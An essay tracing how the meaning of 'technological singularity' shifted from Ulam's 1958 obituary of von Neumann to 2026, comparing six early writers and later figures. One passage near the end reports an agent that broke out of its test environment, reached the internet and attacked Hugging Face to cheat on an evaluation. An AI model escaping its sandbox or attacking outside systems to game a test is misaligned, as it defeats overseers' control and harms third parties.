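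Moravec's patient has to stay alive until the surgeon is ready, but the wait makes no difference to Tipler's dead. They would experience no time between dying and waking up, whether human-level machines arrive in 2030 or a thousand years later. Prisco asked Tipler why, in that case, anyone should work hard now. Tipler answered that it was our duty, and that if we slacked off, the slacker might be the only version of us on record for the computers to revive. With brute force, however, they would revive every version.

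## How the word changed its meaning between 1958 and 2026

Physicists had already defined the kind of singularity in Tipler's theory, but nobody has had the authority to define the technological singularity, and writers have kept changing what the word covers. The recorded history of the technological singularity begins with Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of John von Neumann.

### Von Neumann's remark

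The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an account of his friend's life, the year after von Neumann died. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people lived. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

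Ulam didn't say which of them used the word. He put von Neumann's remark in quotation marks in the previous sentence, but not in the one containing "singularity". On the next page, he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Mathematicians use analytic continuation to extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it, and a singularity is a point where the method can fail. Ulam was therefore applying this kind of language to history himself, so "singularity" may have been his word. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that December, Ulam (1957) also explained that he had written the article "in haste" to meet a deadline.

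In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function behaves about as wildly as a function can, coming as close as you like to every possible value. Nothing in the sentence shows that either man intended this as an image of an unpredictable future, though it would be a good one.

The remark doesn't mention intelligent machines, though von Neumann worked on computers and the nervous system in his last years. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The two men seem to have been discussing how people would live and what they would care about. The remark contains at most one of the five elements, a mild form of unpredictability.

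Vinge quoted the passage in 1993 and commented that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of "normal progress". He kept the word but attributed the singularity to superhuman minds. Without them, he thought, progress would end, as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. Stent had allowed that the development of transhuman intelligence would upset his forecast, and Vinge expected that development. Vinge's essay mentions all five elements, though immortality appears only in his best case. The quotation doesn't prove that he got the word from Ulam, because he had already explained it in 1983 by comparing the transition to a black hole.

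### Who cited whom

If the six writers passed a doctrine from one to another, their citations and acknowledgements should show some trace of it. The table lists the clearest links.

| Writer | Others of the six he drew on or discussed | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Minsky | His 1961 survey of artificial intelligence |
| Solomonoff | Minsky | The society of mind |
| Minsky | Vinge, Moravec | Vinge's novella; the word "mind-children" |
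| Moravec | Vinge | The singularity, in 1999 |
| Tipler | Moravec | The falling price of computing; resurrection |
| Vinge | Good, Minsky, Moravec, Tipler | The runaway; the structure of a superhuman mind; hardware; living as long as the universe |

Minsky and Moravec are mentioned most often, by three writers each, but none of those writers cited either man for a view of the singularity. On that subject, Vinge drew on Good, and Moravec drew on Vinge. Moravec had put forward his own version of Good's argument in 1978, so he didn't need Vinge for the idea, but he did adopt Vinge's name for it. His web pages at Carnegie Mellon include a copy of Vinge's essay.

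Few citations connect Solomonoff to the other writers. His 1985 paper has four references: work by the makers of Eurisko, work by a group studying how scientists discover laws, Minsky's forthcoming book and one of his own reports. It cites neither Good nor von Neumann. Vinge's annotated list of thirty sources omits Solomonoff, and Moravec worked out equations similar to Solomonoff's in 1999 without mentioning him.

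Vinge's reference to Tipler doesn't commit him to the Omega Point. He cited Dyson alongside Barrow and Tipler, and Dyson's theory of how life could last conflicts with theirs.

Citations can miss influence, however. Vinge attributed to Good a "Meta-Golden Rule", which tells us to treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He clearly remembered hearing about it in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had published it. Solomonoff may likewise have heard about the intelligence explosion in conversation. He and Minsky had both attended the Dartmouth meeting, and Minsky knew Good.

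### The Extropians and the Singularitarians

In the 1990s a group of technological optimists called the Extropians took up the word. Max More and Tom Morrow had started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and an email list followed in 1991. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, thousands of people subscribed over the following decade, though most Extropians never met another.

In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Hibbert, Eder and colleagues used "singularity" to mean the time when technological progress is fastest, a meaning that none of the six writers had given it. They reasoned that agriculture feeds more people, more people have more ideas, and so the next invention comes sooner. They expected this acceleration to end as technology approached physical limits such as the speed of light, so progress must be fastest at some point. They chose the word because that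 point occurs only once.

This definition keeps only rapid progress. Minds better than ours could speed things up, but the argument doesn't depend on them, and it doesn't make the future unknowable. Hibbert and colleagues noted that Vinge instead meant a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful, and objected that such a horizon would recede as people approached it.

Their date nevertheless depended on computers. They estimated that the brain handles 10¹⁷ bits a second. In 1998, the cost of hiring one engineer would buy about a hundred personal computers, which together handled 2 × 10¹² bits a second, a fifty-thousandth as much. If computing power doubled every two years, the same money would buy computers that matched the brain's rate in about 31 years, in 2029 or 2030. The authors reported, however, that the most common guess was about 2035.

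The Extropians also discussed the singularity alongside mind transfer and freezing the dead for later revival. For mind transfer, they preferred the word "uploading" to "downloading" because downloading suggests moving a file to a smaller computer, and they expected the new machine to have more room than the brain. Tipler later used "downloading". The Extropians' definition of the singularity doesn't require uploading, but someone who met both ideas on the same mailing list could easily mistake them for a single idea.

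Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined it as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works to bring it about. The word now required action as well as belief, and the "Singularity" in it referred to the event rather than the concept. Yudkowsky rated commitment at roughly 25 per cent for helping when a chance came up, 50 per cent for looking for chances and 80 per cent for planning and creating them.

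Yudkowsky also said that anyone who expected a mystical event, or who wanted to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind, had to use another name. But he let Singularitarians disagree about what the singularity would be. They could expect faster economic growth that ended poverty, private paradises for uploaded minds, or something impossible to predict. He argued that these beliefs should make little difference to what a person did.

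That was a mistake, because people preparing for faster growth should worry about jobs and poverty, while people preparing for a superhuman machine should worry about its goals. Yudkowsky himself soon came to see those goals as the central problem.

The best outcome he hoped for in 2000 was "life without bound, without end" for every human being, though he accepted that it might be unattainable. Immortality had been part of Vinge's best case, and now it was among the goals of a movement. In *The Plan to Singularity*, from the same period, he set 2010 as the target date and explained why 2005 would be better.

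The activist meaning didn't last. In 2005, Kurzweil used "Singularitarian" for anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, which requires no action. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that people who kept to the activist meaning should call themselves "Elder Singularitarians", according to a reference entry on the Alignment Forum. According to an article in Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014), few people were willing to call themselves Singularitarians, even though "singularity" got far more Google hits than "transhumanism".

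### Kurzweil's date

Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone else to bring the word to a general audience, and he changed its meaning as he did so. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast the state of technology in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He expected people and machines to have merged so fully by 2099 that "life expectancy" would no longer mean anything for an intelligent being. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) applied Vinge's word to these forecasts and dated the Singularity to 2045.

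The forecasts rest on what Kurzweil called the law of accelerating returns. As Sandberg explains it, each stage of evolution or technology produces better methods, which nature or people use to create the next. This makes progress exponential. Success also attracts more money and effort, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. When one method reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, another replaces it.

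Suppose knowledge W grows at the rate dW/dt = kW. If k is constant, W grows exponentially. If k also grows exponentially, W follows an exponential of an exponential, like one of Moravec's 2003 curves. W is still finite on every date, so Kurzweil's law contains no mathematical singularity.

Solomonoff's equations go to infinity at a particular time, but Kurzweil's curve has no such point, so he had to choose a threshold to arrive at 2045. He picked the year in which the non-biological intelligence created would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. A threshold of a million times would have put the date about ten years earlier, assuming that capacity doubles every year. His date therefore combines a forecast of how much computing there will be with a judgement about how much is enough to transform human life.

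Kurzweil expected machines to reach human level in 2029, sixteen years before his singularity, so Vinge referred to him in 2005 when describing soft takeoffs. People would have time to join in. Kurzweil thought they would put tiny machines in their brains and gradually do more of their thinking outside the brain, which would make the machines part of us instead of our successors.

Of the five elements, Kurzweil kept human-level machines and self-improvement, made immortality central, and largely gave up suddenness. He kept unpredictability only in a mild form, since he acknowledged that it is hard to see past the singularity but wrote at length about what lies there.

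Kurzweil kept his two main dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024). He expected the most careful and well-informed people to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030, when medicine would add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passed. They could still die in accidents, so he relied on backups of the mind, as Moravec had.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

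By 2007 Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" that people were mashing different ideas together under one word. He separated them into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so we should expect more change than in the past | Change follows smooth curves, so we can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
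| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future different in kind | The future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and intelligence surges far past ours | Good, Yudkowsky |

In the strong claim about an explosion, intelligence grows like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 others of the same size, a single improvement leads to an average of only nine more before the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements on average. The core claim is only that the loop exists, so it could be true in either case.

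The core claim of accelerating change, as Yudkowsky states it, requires none of the five elements. The event horizon combines unpredictability with minds better than ours, and the intelligence explosion combines such minds with self-improvement and, in its strong form, suddenness. Like Vinge, he allowed that these minds could be people with computers connected to their brains as well as machines. Immortality, which he had described warmly in 2000, belongs to none of the schools, so someone who learned the subject from this essay would not know that the word had ever been connected with living forever.

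The scheme was not entirely new, since Sandberg traces the same three groups to Bostrom's contribution to the 1998 debate. The scheme also oversimplifies Vinge's view, because he began his 1993 essay with accelerating progress and quoted Good on the intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky wrote that the event horizon was the original meaning of the word. That claim fits Vinge's statements of 1982 and 1983, which stressed how far the world would pass beyond our understanding. It fits Vinge's 1993 essay less well, because there he called superhumanity the essence of the Singularity. It also doesn't fit Yudkowsky's own *The Plan to Singularity*, where he gives the "old definition" as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The word has at least three possible original meanings, depending on whether one starts with Ulam, the *Omni* column or the 1993 essay.

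He was also slightly unfair to the Extropians when he complained that their definition, the time of fastest progress, lacked separate premises and conclusions. They did give premises (the feedback between people and ideas, and the limits set by physics), but they said little about why the moment of fastest progress should matter more than the years before and after it.

### Replacing the word

In 2010, Chalmers instead reserved "singularity" for the intelligence explosion Good had described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He placed this between two existing uses, a loose one for rapid change with unpredictable results and a strict one for a point where speed or intelligence becomes infinite. His meaning keeps greater-than-human machines and self-improvement, but it doesn't require the suddenness Vinge had in mind, since Chalmers allowed decades for each step. It also makes the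 word almost redundant, because "intelligence explosion" already meant the same thing.

LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, also lists several meanings of "singularity" in its reference entry and states that the site broadly focuses on the intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's organization dropped the word from its name. He had helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, and by 2009 it was defining the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. That year Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, opened at a NASA research centre in California and offered courses on fast-changing technologies of every kind. In late 2012 the university bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion, becoming the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013.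 The people who worried about an intelligence explosion thus left the name to those who used it more broadly, to mean accelerating change.

Bostrom did without the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014), complaining that people had used it in many different senses and that it had picked up utopian associations. He wrote instead about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and it leaves open how quickly such a machine would arrive, whether it would improve itself and whether anyone would live longer as a result. Bostrom used "takeoff" for the question of speed and "intelligence explosion" for a fast takeoff driven by self-improvement, so a reader could accept superintelligence and reject the explosion without seeming inconsistent.

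### The singularity in the present tense

Company heads brought back the older word, "singularity". On 10 June 2025, Altman (2025) announced in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He thought people were close to building digital superintelligence and that the experience so far was "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

Altman used the physicists' image differently from Vinge. Someone who falls into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the event horizon, but could never come back. Altman's event horizon is a point of no return that people can pass without noticing, whereas Vinge's is a limit on what people can see from outside. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon*, used the phrase instead for the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

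Altman thought self-improvement had begun in a small way. AI tools were helping his researchers work faster on AI, which he called a "larval version" of machines improving themselves. But he expected progress to look like one smooth curve to people living through it. His use of the word therefore still included very capable machines and self-improvement, but not suddenness, at least as people would experience it. He didn't claim that people would become immortal, and pointed out that they still died of disease.

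The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his views but objected to the word "gentle". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. A gradual change can still be unsafe, as with Moravec's robots, which would outclass humanity over decades.

Other company leaders have used these terms differently. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that some people expect superior intelligence to build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days, a view he called "the Singularity". He rejected it because he thought experiments, factories and human institutions would slow the change, and predicted that AI might compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. His co-founder Jack Clark told the International Monetary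 Fund in 2026 that the singularity was in its early stages, so he evidently didn't mean a change that takes seconds. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta avoided the word in July 2025 and wrote that "superintelligence" was now in sight.

A year after his essay, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported that Elon Musk had said much the same in reply to a post about recent advances. The post covered an incident from the week before, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

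Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, didn't accept this as proof. He thought the singularity would involve people losing control of an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The agent was still pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. Jackson's test is separate from the five elements, because a machine no cleverer than a person could have its own goals and escape, while a far more intelligent one could remain under control, as Good hoped his would.

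Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman with Kurzweil, and describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict progress. That description fits Vinge much better. Kurzweil's curve has no break, so on this point he and Altman are fairly close. But Kurzweil gave his singularity a threshold and a date, so we can check in 2045 whether he was right. If the singularity is gradual and has already started, as Altman believes, each new AI ability can count as evidence for it, and it is hard to say what would count against it.

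Many researchers who study the possibility directly now use Good's phrase instead. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They kept the ideas of human-level machines, self-improvement and suddenness, but had to reject the strong form of unpredictability because preparing would otherwise have little point.

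Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" has also begun to need qualification. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill distinguished explosions in which machines improve only AI software from those in which they also improve chip design, and from those in which they improve chip production as well. A software explosion could in principle happen on existing chips, while one that depends on making more chips has to wait for people or robots to build the factories.

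## Whether one doctrine unites the six writers

Later writers could split the singularity into narrower terms because one can accept some of its claims without the others, and the six original writers had already combined them in different ways. In the table, an element is central if a writer's main conclusions depend on it, and present if he held it but could have dropped it without changing those conclusions. It is absent if he said too little to commit himself, and denied if he said something that conflicts with it.

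| Writer | Human-level machines | Self-improvement | Suddenness | Unpredictability | Immortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Central | Central | Central | Absent | Absent |
| Solomonoff | Central | Central | Central | Absent | Absent |
| Vinge | Present | Present | Present | Central | Present |
| Moravec | Central | Present | Present | Denied | Present |
| Minsky | Central | Present | Absent | Absent | Present |
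| Tipler | Central | Absent | Absent | Denied | Central |

Only Vinge held all five elements. Good and Solomonoff have identical rows, and human-level machines are the only element that all six writers held.

### The doubtful cells

Vinge made the word famous, but his row may look weak because he cared most about superhumanity, which doesn't require a machine if biologists can improve the brain. In 1993 he called an intellectual runaway the essence of the Singularity, which would make self-improvement central. But when he reduced his view to two claims in 1998, he left out self-improvement and called very rapid change a side effect.

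Three other cells in the table each depend on a few words. Good once said that society would change "in an unimaginable way", Solomonoff expected new technology to bewilder people, and Minsky called the evolution of self-improving programs "rapid". Even if all these remarks counted, only three writers would hold that the change is unpredictable, and five that it is sudden.

Moravec expected robots to surpass people even if nobody ever moved a mind out of a brain. This suggests that immortality was not central to his view, although DeLashmutt, in *A better life through information technology?*, treats his robots mainly as an answer to human mortality. Tipler denies unpredictability, but his forecast doesn't cover what superhuman minds would think, so he and Vinge could both be right about predictability.

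Tipler's position on self-improvement matters most, because it determines whether the six writers share one element or two. He expected an endless line of ever more capable machines to succeed our species, but never said that they would design one another. Under his definition of life, natural selection could produce such machines.

### A shared core, but a thin one

All six writers expected technology to produce minds greater than ours. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses human intelligence, and Solomonoff expected a machine with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. Vinge and Moravec expected superhuman minds within decades. Minsky thought machines would go beyond our level, and Tipler expected minds to keep growing until the end of time.

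This belief can be disputed, and most of the people Vinge talked to in the 1990s doubted that machines could match human minds at all. But it leaves out when greater minds will arrive, how people will produce them and what they will do, and a person can accept it and still think that nothing extraordinary is coming. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) describes a critic who took this view, the physicist Eric Chaisson. He compared galaxies, living things and machines by how much energy flows through each gram of them per second. He accepted that change is accelerating and that something beyond human intelligence will emerge, but saw no reason to think this step "any more important" than earlier ones.

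The shared core is more substantial without Tipler. The other five writers all expected machines to design better machines, and that claim explains why Good, Solomonoff, Vinge and Moravec expected a sudden change. But it supports only part of what most of the five believed. Vinge's unknowable future requires only minds greater than ours, however they arise. Surgeons could carry out Moravec's and Minsky's brain replacements even if no machine ever designed a better one.

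### Which elements support one another

The five elements form ten pairs. In most pairs, one element makes the other somewhat more likely, but for every pair, at least one writer held one element without the other.

| Pair | How one could make the other likelier | One without the other |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines, self-improvement | A machine that can do a person's work can help to design machines | Tipler held only the first |
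| Human-level machines, suddenness | Factories can build workers faster than people can raise and train them | Minsky held only the first |
| Human-level machines, unpredictability | New kinds of mind may do things nobody has thought of | Moravec held only the first |
| Human-level machines, immortality | A computer running a transferred mind is a human-level machine | Good held only the first |
| Self-improvement, suddenness | Better designers may finish the next design sooner | Minsky held only the first |
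| Self-improvement, unpredictability | Each generation may be less like the minds we know | Moravec held only the first |
| Self-improvement, immortality | Better researchers may learn to stop ageing or copy a brain | Tipler held only the second |
| Suddenness, unpredictability | Forecasters have less time to correct their mistakes | Solomonoff held only the first |
| Suddenness, immortality | Fast research could help people who are already alive | Good held only the first |
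| Unpredictability, immortality | Neither helps the other | Tipler held only the second |

Good made his argument without mentioning immortality, but he might have accepted the idea if someone had asked. Moravec is a stronger example, because he expected machines to design better machines and also expected to understand what was going on.

The table contains only one strict implication, from mind transfer to human-level machines. Immortality in general doesn't imply such machines, since doctors might keep people alive in their own bodies. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) described the people who want to extend human life indefinitely as only "loosely related" to those who discuss the singularity.

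Hutter also showed that sudden progress need not involve self-improvement. He distinguished a speed explosion, in which computing power rises rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which minds become far more intelligent. If a computer running a society of simulated people became a thousand times faster, and everything in their world sped up equally, they would notice nothing, because a day's work would still take one of their days. People outside would see a thousand days of activity in one, so progress would be sudden for them even though nobody in the simulation had become cleverer.

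Outsiders might not be able to tell whether the simulated people had become cleverer. Hutter pointed out that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so an advanced society that stored its data efficiently might look like noise from outside. This helps explain why Moravec and Vinge disagreed. Moravec expected to be one of the fast minds, to whom the change might not seem sudden or mysterious. Vinge was asking what people could know before the change, when everyone is still an outsider.

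### Dated forecasts and an unknowable future

Some elements become incompatible when writers state them strongly. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can know that people will live forever in it. Vinge avoided this problem by describing immortality as part of the best case instead of predicting it.

Dated forecasts have a similar problem. Hutter quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, which assumes that computing speed doubles every two years. Once machines do the research, speed doubles every two years of the machines' own time, so each doubling takes half as many calendar years as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter observes that Moore's law then, in a sense, predicts its own breakdown.

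A forecaster can therefore use a steady exponential curve to estimate when machines will take over research, but has no good reason to extend it past that date. Vinge stayed within this limit, giving dates for the arrival of superhuman intelligence but declining to forecast ordinary life afterwards. Tipler expected human-level machines by about 2030, but extended a trend in average wealth for another four centuries, as though the machines would have no effect on it.

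### Who influenced whom

The six writers' ideas don't share a common origin either. Good and Solomonoff accepted the same three elements for much the same reasons, but Solomonoff didn't cite Good. Tipler credited Moravec, but not for the idea of self-improving machines.

Vinge drew on all the others except Solomonoff, and only he held all five elements. This may be why the elements later looked like a single set of beliefs. Someone who read about Good, Moravec and Tipler in Vinge's essay would find their ideas side by side, and could easily suppose that each of them accepted the others' ideas. But Good, Solomonoff and Moravec had published their main arguments before 1993, so they can't have taken the combination from him.

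### One argument with optional additions

One could find a single doctrine by taking Good's intelligence explosion as the core and treating unpredictability and immortality as optional. Chalmers did roughly this when he reserved "singularity" for the explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise lists Good and Solomonoff among defenders of a single hypothesis.

The advantage of this answer is that people can test the premises of Good's argument. The answer describes Good and Solomonoff very well and Moravec fairly well, but it excludes Tipler and makes Vinge's most distinctive claim optional. A defender could reasonably reply that Tipler was writing about the end of the universe and never belonged in the group, but the defender would then be conceding that one doctrine does not unite all six.

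Eden proposed a broader core. After almost a decade of research, he concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. He reached this agreement by defining the last two very loosely. The thing that accelerates can be intelligence, the computing power a dollar buys, economic output or the flow of energy. The discontinuity can take a few hours or several decades, and people would have to prepare for those in completely different ways.

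Eden found that his three features covered two very different scenarios. In one, superintelligent machines become one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the other, people merge with technology and overcome disease and ageing. Two people who agree on the definition and expect the singularity may therefore expect opposite outcomes.

### Rival schools

Yudkowsky thought the disagreements were deeper, because the three schools he distinguished tend to contradict one another in their strong forms. If he is right, people who treat "the singularity" as one theory are combining claims that can't all be true.

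The scheme classifies claims better than it classifies people. Vinge belongs to the event horizon school, but he also took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good. Solomonoff used a steady trend in computing costs up to the point where machines join the research, then switched to equations that include their work. He could therefore put a date on an explosion while avoiding the contradiction in Yudkowsky's example, where forecasters keep using the old trend after that point.

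None of the schools includes Tipler's resurrection of the dead or Minsky's replacement brains. The six writers disagreed sharply in places, most clearly when Moravec rejected Vinge's claim that the future would be unknowable. But Good and Moravec had no comparable disagreement. Calling all six rivals would be as much an exaggeration as saying they shared a single doctrine.

### A religious pattern

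Scholars of religion have suggested that a shared hope unites these writers. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI.

Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) takes Moravec and Kurzweil as its main examples and cites Minsky's 1994 article in support. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the body causes alienation because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and then dies. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Evolution replaces God's plan, and uploaded minds replace people in glorified bodies.

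DeLashmutt added Tipler to this group. He argued that Moravec, Kurzweil and Tipler all look to technology for the salvation that Christians expect from God, though Tipler wanted to save the universe as well as the people in it. DeLashmutt objected that their proposals would only postpone death, whereas Christians believe Christ has defeated it. The theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg was a little more sympathetic to Tipler. He thought Christians did not need a detour through computers, but he didn't rule out that life might develop as Tipler described.

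This reading fits Tipler very well, since he set out to show that physics implies the resurrection of the dead. It fits Moravec less well, because he expected people who transferred their minds to lose their individuality eventually, whereas the saved in a Christian heaven remain themselves. It doesn't fit Good or Solomonoff at all, as neither complained about having a body or offered a way to escape it.

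Geraci also argued that the technological beliefs result from the religious ones. His best evidence is a comparison with Japan, where Shinto followers see sacred power in manufactured objects as well as natural ones. Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots, so people there could honour robots without hoping to become robots themselves. The comparison shows that other attitudes to robots are possible, but it doesn't show that Moravec got his ideas from the Bible, because people can want to avoid death without having an apocalyptic tradition.

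Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have made a broader claim of this kind about seven movements, which they call "TESCREAL". Torres explained in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the word stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four mostly concern improving human beings and spreading through space. The others concern better reasoning, doing as much good as possible and giving great weight to the far future. Torres regards transhumanism as a secular religion, singularitarianism as a variation on it, and all seven movements as "a single entity extended across time", like towns that have grown into one another.

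The argument relies mainly on where the movements came from and on people who belong to several of them at once. It may describe the circles in which the word "singularity" spread from the late 1980s, but Good, Solomonoff and Moravec had published their first versions by then. Gebru and Torres also trace the bundle to eugenics, as the full title of the paper on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page indicates. Good did make a eugenic proposal, which was to breed geniuses in case machine intelligence reached a limit. But he offered this as a substitute for the intelligence explosion, which doesn't depend on it.

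Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats people who believe one of the TESCREAL ideas as if they believed all the others. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan still finds the label useful for pointing out assumptions that opponents share. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about much but both believe in electing leaders.

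### A family of ideas

The six writers agreed that human minds aren't the best possible, which made it worth arguing about what would come next, but they disagreed about the answer. Their views are therefore a family of ideas. Of the fifteen possible pairs of writers, thirteen share at least two elements. The other two pairs, Tipler with Good and Tipler with Solomonoff, share only the idea of human-level machines.

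Several people who studied the later literature came to a similar view. Eden recalled that by 2009 writers disagreed about the singularity's causes, consequences and timescale, about whether it was an event or a period, and even about whether it would be the first. He wondered then whether the idea was coherent at all. The book he went on to edit with three colleagues has a plural title, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who reviewed it favourably, thought it showed that the concept was ambiguous. Another reviewer, the futurist David Wood, thought there was "too much dissent over fundamentals" for singularity studies to count as a field yet, and that the contributors often talked past one another.

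Vinge had noticed the problem earlier. In the 1998 message that contained his two claims, he wrote that discussions of his work had usually "spread out to things quite different".

Calling the six writers a family is informative, even though almost any group of writers about the future overlaps somewhere. The six are connected by their beliefs rather than by the word "singularity", which only Vinge regularly used for a technological event. The others' beliefs overlapped before most of them had adopted any common name. Good, Solomonoff, Vinge and Moravec form a close group around self-improvement and suddenness, and Vinge, Moravec, Minsky and Tipler form a looser one around immortality. Because Vinge and Moravec belong to both groups, a reader can move from Good's machines that design machines to Tipler's resurrected dead without noticing that the subject has changed.

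### Judging the claims one at a time

People who treat the five elements as a package will misjudge the evidence for each of them. Suppose the elements are independent and someone gives each a 50 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is then about 3 per cent. If human-level machines arrive, that chance doubles to about 6 per cent, while the chance of immortality stays at 50 per cent. If immortality later proves impossible, the chance of the whole package falls to zero, though the other elements are as likely as before. The real elements aren't fully independent, so evidence for one should sometimes raise confidence in another, but only as far as the connection between them justifies.

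Thorstad's argument applies to only some of the claims associated with the singularity. He was willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputed only the accelerating growth that is supposed to follow. A person could accept his whole argument and still expect machines to replace most office workers.

Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, applied one objection to several elements. He wrote that the parallels with religion "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies", and that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. Those failed prophecies are a reason to distrust anyone who promises salvation by a certain date. But engineers can test a machine's intelligence directly. By the end of 2026 machines were solving research problems in mathematics, while nobody had moved a human mind into a robot, so the comparison with religion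 can't be equally good evidence against both predictions.

Critics can also refute a claim that no serious writer made. Eden complained that critics often attack the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, in which malevolent machines hunt people. Most of the scholars he studied rejected that story and worried instead about machines that were indifferent to people.

Evidence for one element needs the same care. Kurzweil expected human-level machines in 2029 and, around 2030, medical progress fast enough to keep the best-informed people ahead of ageing. If the first forecast proves correct, many people will probably take the second more seriously. But Thorstad cites research showing that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Intelligent machines may reverse that decline,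 but the evidence would have to come from patients living longer, however well computers perform on tests.
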